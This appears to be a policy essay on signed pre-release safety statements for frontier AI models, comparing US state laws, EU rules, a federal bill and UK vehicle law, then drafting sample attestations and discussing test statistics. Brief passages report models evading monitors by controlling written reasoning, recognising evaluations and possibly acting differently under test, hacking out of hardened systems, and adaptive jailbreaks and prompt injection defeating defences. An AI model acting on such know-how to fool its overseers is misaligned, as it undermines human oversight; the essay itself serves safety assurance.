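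Anthropic cautiously supported the amended bill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its possible harms. Among the benefits, he included requiring developers to write safety protocols and be honest with the public about them (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected chiefly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how they were used, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He did not object to the officer's signature. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations.

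### California settles for publication

After the veto, Newsom convened experts to devise a framework for regulating frontier models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, came out of that work. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing the first, and it took effect in January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

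The law excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI model that includes frontier models. A developer can therefore use the exclusion if a textbook contains the same information, but not if the only other source is a competitor's chatbot. This settles, for one legal purpose, a small part of the dispute over absolute and marginal risk.

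A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a safety framework. Among other things, the framework must describe the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its management of risks from models it uses internally. The company chooses the thresholds. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

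A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer's report must include basic information such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under the framework. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule.

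SB 53 does not require an officer to sign any of these disclosures. The company mostly reports which assessments it carried out, what the results were and which outsiders it involved. It must also follow its own framework, so it can face a claim that it did not. It never has to state that the model is safe enough to release. If an assessment finds that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, the company can publish an accurate summary and release the model the same day without breaking SB 53, as long as its framework allows the release.

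California's SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. This exception works much like a knowledge qualifier, except that sincerity alone is not enough. The prohibition also covers statements outside the transparency report, so it would apparently already apply to a signed attestation about a model's catastrophic risk if a developer chose to publish one.

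There is a decent case for asking developers to publish instead of certify. A legislature that can't say how much risk is acceptable can still require companies to disclose what they found, and outsiders can then compare developers and argue for a limit. But readers have to judge the results themselves, often from summaries that the company wrote and may have redacted. The legislature seems to have known that disclosure was only a partial solution, since it wrote in its findings that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

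### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces that text with one very close to California's, with the same kind of framework, the same report at deployment and the same exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers in both states started with a limit on the risk of releasing a model but ended up requiring developers to describe that risk instead. Without such a limit, an officer has much less to certify compliance with, apart from the company's own framework.

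New York added a requirement that large developers have a current "disclosure statement" on file before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement must identify the company, its offices, its main owners and three contact people, but it doesn't have to include anything about the safety of a model. A privately held company must list anyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or who held one in the past five years. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change.

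New York could still come to require a signature on the disclosure statement. The Act does not list one among the statement's contents, but a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will prescribe the statement's form and may require further information. The department already makes banks and insurers file an annual statement on their compliance with its cybersecurity rules, signed by the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer, so it might ask AI developers for a signature too.

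Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, includes a duty to hire an independent third party every year to audit compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the law's main advance on the California and New York laws. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the transparency report must contain the same basic facts about the model and, for large developers, the same summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, and developers may again put these in a system card.

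The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers' framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must address whether the developer substantially complied with its framework, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm. Readers can then compare an outsider's finding on compliance with the developer's own account, but the developer still wrote the standard. These law firms describe no duty for a company officer to sign for a model's safety, and neither does the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

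The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, because the big developers operate in all three states. If so, the American standard for a pre-deployment safety statement is an unsigned company report on assessments that the company designed.

### The EU's signed declaration, for other systems

Article 47 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to draw up and sign a declaration of conformity for each system. The provider must keep the declaration available to national authorities for ten years after putting the system on the market. High-risk systems include AI for screening job applicants, scoring creditworthiness and grading students, as well as safety components of some regulated products.

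Under Annex V of the Act, the declaration must identify the system and the provider. It must state that the provider alone is responsible for issuing it, and that the system conforms to the Act and to any other relevant EU law that requires such a declaration. It must also name any harmonised standards the provider relied on, and give the signer's name and function and say on whose behalf they signed. The Act lets the company choose who signs, so the signer need not be a senior officer.

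This is a traditional European conformity claim, similar to the one a toy maker signs, but the requirements behind it are less definite. Under Article 9, the provider must reduce risks until it judges the overall residual risk acceptable. As with SB 1047, anyone who declares conformity with all the requirements is therefore also adopting a judgment about acceptable risk.

Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are supposed to make that judgment easier. Once the Commission has published their references, a provider that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for the AI standards, and the EU has since put off the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest. Light-sport aircraft makers were briefly in the same position in early 2026, when they had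 a new rule but no finished standard to declare against. Without the standards, a company signing an Article 47 declaration would have to work out for itself what, for example, an "appropriate level of accuracy" means.

The declaration also covers only a system with an intended purpose. If a company builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model, someone will eventually sign a declaration for the tool, but Article 47 does not require one for the underlying model merely because it is powerful.

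### The EU code and its reasons for proceeding

The AI Act has separate provisions for frontier models. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess and mitigate those risks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this class. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives providers one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined.

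A company that follows the Code's safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model on the market. It may sometimes finish the full report a little later if it supplies an interim one. The report describes the model and documents how the company identified, analysed and mitigated systemic risks. It must also explain in detail why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable, including the safety margins it applied. The company must describe the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to proceed, including whether outsiders influenced the decision. These last two requirements would be worth copying in any attestation.

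The Code does require a developer to tell a regulator, before or around release, that its model is fit to release. This claim has two weaknesses as an attestation. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the report is better evidence of whether its reasoning is consistent than of whether its limit is right. The Code also does not require a named officer to sign the report, so the claim is made by the company as a whole. The public may see much less of the report than the AI Office does, because the Code requires published summaries only where necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risks.

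### A White House pledge and a federal bill

The White House accord of September 2026 has named signers, which the state laws lack. But it is a pledge, so the signers make no claim about a model that they would have to answer for.

Representative Jay Obernolte's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), would give outside review more legal force. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

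In a simplified version of such a test, an assessor might expect a model to bring benefits worth $50 billion and estimate a 1% chance that it will cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. A less useful model, with expected benefits of $500 million and a 0.1% chance of the same catastrophe, has an expected loss of $1 billion. It fails, even though it is one-tenth as likely to cause a disaster. The bill does not prescribe this arithmetic, but any test that weighs benefits against risks will allow more danger from a more useful model. Many people would accept that for a medicine, where the patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit, but it is harder to defend when the people who might die in an attack are not the ones who profit from the model.

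The definition supplies a missing threshold but doesn't solve the measurement problem. No one has a sound way to estimate the 1% in the example, and forecasts of a model's benefits are hardly more reliable. The bill leaves that problem to independent verifiers, who would propose their own benchmarks and methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security when applying for a licence. Two licensed verifiers could presumably use different methods and reach different conclusions about the same developer.

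None of the bill's duties requires an officer of the developer to certify anything about safety. The developer must publish a transparency report before or at deployment, as in California, and large developers must file a statement of identity, owners and contacts much like New York's. The signatures come from outsiders:

- For large developers, a lead auditor signs a yearly audit that covers whether the company has substantially complied with its own framework.
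- For very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, the verifier's lead partner signs an assessment report at least every six months. The signature certifies that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the verifier was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the regulations.
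- After the developer has responded to the verifier's recommendations, the lead partner signs a separate opinion on whether the developer's actions are adequate to ensure acceptable levels of risk mitigation.

That last opinion comes closest to a signed fitness claim in the current American laws and bills described here. But its signer works for the verifier and has less control over the model than anyone senior at the developer. The opinion concerns the developer's corrective actions and need not address a particular release. The bill also does not tie it to a release date, so a company could deploy a new model between two assessments. The verifier would, however, have to report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

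The bill's rule on false statements is also narrower than California's. It applies to the transparency report and covers only inaccuracies or false impressions that the developer knowingly creates. A developer that sincerely but unreasonably believed a false claim could break California's rule without breaking the bill's.

The FRONTIER Act would also make it harder for a state to revive the idea in SB 1047. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning the disclosure of information about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. That ban would very likely cover a state law that made an officer sign a statement about a model's catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether the word "new" would exempt the laws that California, New York and Illinois have already passed.

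### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | What the developer must state | When | Does a named officer of the developer sign? | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, April 2024 draft | Compliance with the bill's duties | Every year | Yes, the chief technology officer or above, under penalty of perjury | Conformity |
| California SB 1047, as passed (vetoed) | Compliance, possible critical harms, and the risk that the safety protocol is insufficient | Within 30 days after first release or use, then every year | Yes, the chief technology officer or above, without the perjury clause | Conformity, with a fitness claim inside it |
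| California SB 53 (in force) | Its safety framework; summaries of risk assessments and results | Framework continuously; report at or before deployment | No | Mainly process |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | As in California, plus identity, owners and contacts | Report at or before deployment; disclosure statement before operating, renewed every two years | The Act lists no signature, but a state office will set the form of the disclosure statement | Mainly process |
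| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028) | Much as in California; an outsider audits compliance | Report before deployment; audit every year | Legal summaries describe none | Mainly process, with an outside conformity finding |
| EU AI Act, Article 47 (from December 2027 at the earliest) | That a high-risk system conforms to the Act | Before the system goes on the market | Yes, a named person, whom the company chooses | Conformity, with a judgment about residual risk inside it |
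| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable | By market release, sometimes with an interim report first | No | Fitness, by the company's own criteria |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Future steps, including work with an outside auditor or evaluator | September 2026 | Yes, company executives | None; it is a pledge |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Risk assessments and results; identity, owners and contacts | Report at or before deployment; disclosure statement every year | No; outside auditors and verifiers sign their own reports | Process from the developer; conformity and fitness opinions from outsiders |

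## Deciding what the statement should claim

No American or European law supplies the wording of a signed safety statement for a frontier model, so a developer that wants to sign one has to write its own. Suppose a company is about to release a coding agent called Fettle 4. A customer types an instruction like "fix the bug on the payments page", and the agent edits the customer's code, tests it and deploys it without further help. The company expects customers to start 10 million of these runs a day. Before anyone can sign for Fettle 4, a drafter has to make several choices about the statement. In most of them, the option that tells the reader more also exposes the signer to more risk.

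### Process or fitness

The drafter has to choose between a claim that is easy to verify and one that answers the reader's question. The company could state that it ran twelve named test suites on its agent, Fettle 4, before release. An inspector could check that in an afternoon, but it would still be true if the agent had failed all twelve. Or the company could state that Fettle 4 is safe enough to use. Test logs can't prove that claim, and a single incident, such as the agent wiping a database, can't refute it, because "safe enough" allows for some harm.

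*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal regulation from the advocacy group ARI, makes a similar division. Examiners would check whether a developer follows its safety framework, and separately whether the framework is good enough. Accredited private verifiers could eventually do much of the compliance checking, but the government would always judge adequacy itself, because ARI treats that judgment as a matter of public policy.

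I'm not convinced that a private signer should stick to process claims while no government has set a minimum standard. A company that releases Fettle 4 has already judged it safe enough, whether or not anyone signs a statement saying so. If the signature covers only the test logs, the company can avoid defending that judgment. A drafter who chooses a process claim can at least make it more informative by including the results, the pass marks the company set beforehand and any objections from staff.

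### Safe compared with what

"Fettle 4 is safe" is false if it means that the agent will never do harm, and "safe enough" depends on a risk limit that nobody has agreed on. Comparing the agent's risk with one that people already accept avoids both problems. Regulators of self-driving cars have taken this idea furthest.

Section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles*, requires the transport secretary to write principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. The principles guide the minister in deciding whether to authorise a vehicle. They do not determine what a manufacturer signs, but a manufacturer could easily use the same comparison.

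Choosing which human driver to use as the benchmark took years. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had considered a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so a car could drive better than average and still worse than most passengers would tolerate from a taxi driver. In June 2026 the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) proposed a standard "equivalent to" the careful and competent driver, though the Act also allows "higher than". Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had found this unambitious. The department answered that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding one would delay cars that might save lives.

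The department also declined to set a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results, and collision figures become available only after the minister has to decide. The department cites the American robotaxi company Waymo, which reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles, but a company can drive that many miles only by deploying its cars.

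Assessors would therefore look at how the car behaves, such as whether it anticipates hazards, obeys traffic rules and adapts to the weather. The department reasons that cars which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. This is plausible but unproven. The department itself warns that automated vehicles may introduce different risks, so a car could pass every test and still fail in a way that no human driver would.

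None of this is in operation yet. The department still has to consult on the details of authorisation, and the UK Government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* set a target of the second half of 2027 for the remaining legislation. A draft UN regulation with almost the same human benchmark could come into force in early 2027.

California asks the manufacturer for something closer to an absolute claim. Under *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), a manufacturer must certify that it has tested its vehicles and "is satisfied, based on the results", that they are safe for deployment on the state's public roads. Whoever completes a plan or report in the application signs it under penalty of perjury. The DMV finalised new rules on 28 April 2026 that opened the state to self-driving heavy trucks, according to Covington's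 *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

That certification combines a process claim, that the manufacturer tested the vehicles, with a statement of belief, that it is satisfied they are safe. It would be false if the tests never took place or if the manufacturer privately had serious doubts. A fatal crash would not make it false, because the manufacturer may have honestly believed the vehicles were safe. The DMV also requires narrower certifications that are easier to check. For example, the maker of an ordinary car must certify at least 50,000 miles of autonomous driving on public roads, and every maker must certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the conditions it has declared. The DMV then decides for itself whether the system poses an unreasonable risk.

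Britain's comparison with careful drivers gives a signer a rough level of acceptable risk, because people already share the road with such drivers, and a unit of exposure, the mile. General-purpose AI has no obvious equivalent. Drivers all do much the same job, but one model may write software, answer chemistry questions and talk to someone in distress, and no single kind of careful person does all three. Misuse needs a different comparison, between the harm an attacker could do with the model and the harm they could do without it.

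Even a narrower product such as Fettle 4, which does the same work as professional programmers, is hard to compare with them, because few companies record how often their programmers delete a live database. A flaw in the agent could also appear in thousands of customers' runs on the same day, whereas a careless programmer damages one employer's systems.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

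AI developers mostly compare a new model with an older one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), issued with GPT-6 Astra in September, claims that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is a good comparative claim because, if it were false, anyone with access to the models and the tasks could show that by repeating the test.

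OpenAI also disclosed that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of misconduct, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. So "safer than Sol" is ambiguous unless the statement names the measure. The same problem arises with Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model has the best score of any model so far on the company's main behavioural audit. But Anthropic also discloses in the system card that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated when tested as an agent without its production safeguards. A drafter who makes a comparative claim should list the measures on which the new model is worse.

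Any mistake in assessing the older model also affects a comparison with it. In July 2026 Anthropic assessed Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had rated "very low", and found no new concerning properties. Less than six weeks later Anthropic changed its overall rating to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The comparison may have been accurate, but readers who had relied on it now had a less reassuring baseline.

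### How much the signer claims to know

A knowledge qualifier, such as "to the best of my knowledge after reasonable inquiry", makes a statement about what the signer knows rather than what the system will do. Someone who signs "Fettle 4 will not delete data without permission" without a qualifier has made a false statement if the system does so even once, however careful the company was. Few sensible people would sign that about a system whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, and a company that insisted on it might end up with a signer who hadn't understood the risk.

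The qualifier can reward ignorance. In the Opus 5.5 card, for example, Anthropic wrote that it had not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a very serious way around the model's safeguards. A company could write that sentence after searching for months or for an afternoon. The remedy is for the signer to include in the statement what they read, whom they asked and how long the testers searched. An outsider can check whether each of these details is true.

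The wording of OpenAI's announcements about Astra changed considerably within a few weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level of its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. The statement would have been false only if OpenAI had already had enough evidence to rule the capability out, so it would have remained true even if Astra had later turned out to be mediocre at hacking.

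I think that was acceptable because the sentence was a warning. OpenAI acted on it by tightening security and pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. A company should need less evidence to take a precaution than to offer reassurance. The same phrasing would be nearly useless in an attestation, because "we cannot rule out that Fettle 4 is safe" would be true of almost anything.

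On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced the warning with a finding: "We now believe Astra meets" the Critical threshold. Experts had watched the model break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. If this claim is wrong, outsiders could show it, for example by demonstrating that the targets were poorly protected. They could also argue that a browser and an operating system do not amount to "many" systems.

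In the same announcement OpenAI made a qualified fitness claim, that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release" under its framework. Proof that OpenAI's own experts had concluded otherwise would make that false or at least misleading. A severe attack carried out with Astra would be strong evidence against the judgment, but OpenAI could reply that it had claimed only to minimise the risk, by a standard that it wrote itself. (Courts have their own rules on when an opinion counts as a false statement.)

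### Which system, for whom

A broad statement is more useful to customers, who will connect Fettle 4 to tools the company never tried, but a narrow one is easier to defend because the company tested particular versions in particular settings. The statement should specify at least the model version, safeguards, users and uses it covers.

The statement should specify which safeguards and access conditions it covers, as well as which model. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to the general public, while only vetted users get direct access to Mythos, which has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. A statement that "the model is safe enough for release" could be true of only one of them. Test results can also apply to only one version. OpenAI notes that the hacking scores it published for Astra reflect a special access programme,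 not the default product.

A product can also change while its model stays the same. On 29 September, about four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. If an officer had signed a declaration for Astra at release without a clear scope clause, readers would have had to guess whether it covered these agents.

A limit on scope works best when the company enforces it. In California, a self-driving car must be unable to drive itself outside its declared conditions, so the limit holds even if the owner hasn't read the manual. If the statement for Fettle 4 covers only code that the customer has backed up, the company should make the agent check for a backup and not start without one. Otherwise the limit mainly protects the signer, since many customers will ignore it and the statement won't cover their accidents.

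### Admitting the risk that remains

Admitting residual risk protects the signer, though company lawyers may want to leave the admission out because anyone who suffers a loss will quote it. Customers who have read that Fettle 4 will occasionally damage live systems have less reason to feel deceived when it does, and they can keep backups. The admission has to be specific to do any good. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 5.5 described how the company had broadened its alignment tests and added that "it still has limits", which is too vague for any future event to contradict.

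The Opus 5.5 card, like Anthropic's August risk report, describes the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and gives no number. "Low" could mean one chance in 100 or one in a million. A catastrophe would not strictly refute the claim, because unlikely events do happen, and a year without one would not confirm it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, made the related complaint that the reassurance about an earlier model in some places "outruns the evidence".

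The rating still rests on specific claims that outsiders can challenge separately. Anthropic's August risk report lists eight main ones, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its account of the possible threats is sufficient. If researchers found that a model had been hiding a dangerous ability, that would cast doubt on the claim about covert capabilities even if nobody had been hurt. A drafter who can't put a number on a risk can similarly list the beliefs on which a rating of "low" depends.

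Anthropic's findings on weapons are more definite. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, meaning it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It finds that the model has not reached CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a novel weapon. The CB-1 finding is a precaution, much like OpenAI's August warning, and would do little harm if wrong. The CB-2 finding needs a stricter test because it is meant to reassure.

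The claim that Opus 5.5 falls below CB-2 would be false if a team without the relevant experts could use the model to do those experts' part of the work. Nobody can responsibly test this by letting a team finish a novel weapon, so Anthropic relies on partial exercises and a comparison with Mythos 5.1. It found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic had held its judgment of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", but the executive summary for Opus 5.5 does not repeat that caveat. A drafter who relies on an earlier finding should also repeat any doubts stated about it.

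The most testable of the card's main risk findings concerns AI research. Anthropic says its internal measures do not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. This is testable because people know what to measure, even if they may disagree about what counts as "sustained" or "attributable".

### When the statement stops being valid

A statement with no end date may remain in force after the system it describes has changed. California's deployment permits have no expiry date, but a manufacturer needs fresh approval before it makes certain changes, such as driving on new types of road, extending the service area or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Ordinary software updates are not among them. That may be tolerable for a car whose job stays the same, but an update to Fettle 4 could change almost everything the signer relied on.

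I would keep the statement valid through changes that only tighten the safeguards, and end it when the company replaces the model, gives it new powers or loosens a restriction. If every change ended the statement, it would almost always be out of date, because companies adjust their products so often. A company might also delay a security fix to keep its statement valid.

New information should count as well as new software. The EU's Code of Practice already asks developers to describe the conditions under which their justification would fail. For Fettle 4, these might include a set number of serious incidents, a way around the safeguards that the company cannot block within a week, or a fault discovered in one of the tests. Faults in tests are a practical concern. On 22 September, OpenAI noted in Astra's system card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it added Astra's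 results on the new versions.

Ending a statement need not imply that anyone lied. California's DMV can immediately suspend a manufacturer's permit for misrepresenting safety information, but it can also do so if the vehicles pose an imminent hazard, without having to prove dishonesty.

### Four drafts for Fettle 4

All four drafts below cover build 4.1 with its production safeguards switched on. A "serious incident" is a run in which the agent, without permission, deletes or discloses data or alters a live system, and so causes a loss of at least $10,000.

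The process claim might read:

> Between 1 and 28 March we ran the twelve test suites in Annex A on build 4.1. Two engineers who had not worked on the agent read every failure, and Annex A lists all failures they classed as severe.

This statement is false if the company skipped a test suite, if one of the engineers had helped to build the agent, or if the annex omits a severe failure. It describes testing that has already happened, so a later failure, such as Fettle 4 wiping a hospital's records, would not make it false.

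A qualified fitness claim commits the signer to much more:

> I have read Annex A and the written objections in Annex B, and I have asked the heads of testing and security for any evidence against release. I believe build 4.1 is safe enough for businesses to use on code they have backed up. I expect some serious incidents. I know of no undisclosed result that would lead a reasonable engineer to oppose release. This statement no longer applies if we replace the model, give it new powers or loosen its safeguards.

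The statement is false if the signer did not read the annexes, did not ask the two heads, did not believe the conclusion or was hiding a damaging result. Internal messages could prove any of these. A serious incident does not make the statement false, because the signer predicted that some would happen. If the signer was honest and thorough but wrong about the agent, the statement is still true as a report of belief, and critics can argue only that the belief was unreasonable.

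For the comparative claim, the company needs both versions of the agent and a fixed set of tasks:

> On the 200,000 archived tasks in Annex C, Fettle 4 took destructive actions without permission at most half as often as Fettle 3.

Anyone who reruns the tasks and gets a clearly higher ratio has shown that the claim is false. But the claim could be true even if the total number of incidents rose. Suppose customers ran Fettle 3 only 2 million times a day. If Fettle 4 had half the incident rate but ran five times as often, it would cause two and a half times as many incidents. Britain's Act addresses this problem by calling for safer roads overall as well as careful driving. The company could likewise add a forecast of total incidents.

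A numerical bound would make the total explicit:

> In ordinary customer use, fewer than 1 in 100 million runs will cause a serious incident.

A rate of one in a million would mean ten serious incidents every day. At the limit in the draft, customers would suffer one about every ten days, or nine in the first 90 days. Ten incidents in that period would not refute the claim, because chance could easily produce one more than expected. Sixteen or more would be hard to attribute to chance, since that would happen only about 2% of the time if the true rate were at the limit. The company should therefore state how many incidents would lead it to withdraw the claim, and explain how it counts incidents that customers never notice or report. Supporting the limit before release would take about 300 million test runs without a serious incident.

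The words "in ordinary customer use" also matter because the bound for Fettle 4 doesn't cover deliberate attacks. A hacker who finds the one instruction in a billion that makes the agent misbehave will use it repeatedly. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that a statistical certificate can pass or fail only against a stated failure probability and range of inputs. Their proposed method likewise covers a system's own errors and excludes deliberate attacks.

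If the company signs only one of these, I would choose the qualified fitness claim, because it is the only one in which a person takes responsibility for the decision to release. The process claim can then be attached as an annex. I would add the numerical bound for ordinary accidents, which happen often enough for the company to estimate a rate. The company should not give a bound for an attack on a hospital or a power grid, because it has no data from which to calculate one.

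## Assembling the evidence behind the signature

The person who signs for Fettle 4 will probably look at the test results first. Suppose testers give the agent 10,000 realistic tasks, and it never deletes data, discloses it or alters a live system without permission. That might be plenty of evidence for a company with a single programmer, but it is rather little for a product that customers start 10 million times a day.

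### What a clean test can show

If the agent fails in a fraction p of its runs, the chance that it gets through one run without failing is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The testers saw no failures, so they want to know how large p could be before a clean result would have taken remarkable luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance, which gives

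(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms turns this into n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, after n trials without a failure. Statisticians call this result the rule of three.

For 10,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.03%, so at 10 million runs a day the test cannot rule out 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, and many failures would cost the customer less than $10,000. If the testers had seen one failure, the limit would have risen to about 4.7/n, or 0.047%, which is 4,700 failures a day.

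The 95% is easy to misuse. A build whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of a clean test. If the company tests 20 such builds and releases one that passes, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 64%. A clean test is also weaker evidence if engineers fixed the faults that testers found and then reran the same tasks, because they have now tuned the agent to those tasks. A signer should ask how many builds the company tested and whether engineers had already used the test tasks to fix the final build.

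Testing alone cannot feasibly demonstrate very low failure rates, as NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Aviation, for example, has a target of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies of the system running day and night.

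Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around this. Engineers can extrapolate from how quickly bugs become rarer during testing, but testing would still take far too long to support a claim about such low failure rates. They can also run several separately written versions of a program and use the majority output. This greatly improves reliability if the versions fail independently, but John Knight and Nancy Leveson had compared 27 versions of one program in 1986 and found that they failed together much more often than they would by chance. Proving that the versions are independent enough would take as much testing as proving that a single version is reliable enough.

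The argument applies only to very low rates. Supporting the limit proposed for Fettle 4 would take 300 million clean runs, as many as customers will start in a month, which is expensive but not absurd. When failure rates are too low to test, aviation relies on the development process that DO-178C prescribes. AI developers have no process with a comparable record, and the rule of three also suits their tests poorly.

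### Why AI breaks the rule's assumptions

The rule works only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the testers wrote 100 tasks and made 100 small variations of each. If the variations of a task always succeed or fail together, the testers have run 100 independent trials, not 10,000. The limit is then 3%, or 300,000 failures a day.

Customers will phrase requests in ways that no tester thought of, and variation that looks trivial to testers can also change how a model responds. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the form of a harmful request that kept its meaning made leading models switch between refusing and complying at rates of 5% to 20%.

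They will also use the product for longer and for more unusual jobs. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that when employees began limited use of a model trained for long-running tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. A signer would have had no warning of these failures even if the model had scored perfectly on those evaluations. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

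Attackers deliberately break the assumption that test inputs resemble those in use, because they look for inputs that make the system fail. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks got through. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Testers cannot estimate a single failure rate for a product under attack, because the rate depends on the attacker's skill and patience.

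A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from transcripts of real use. Shown one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for their human baseline. Recognition need not change behaviour, although Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 suggest that it sometimes does. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports a warning from David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. He described a scenario in which models aim for a good score under test and then behave completely differently in use. Robinson had an unusually good view of the testing, but he was not reporting a measured result.

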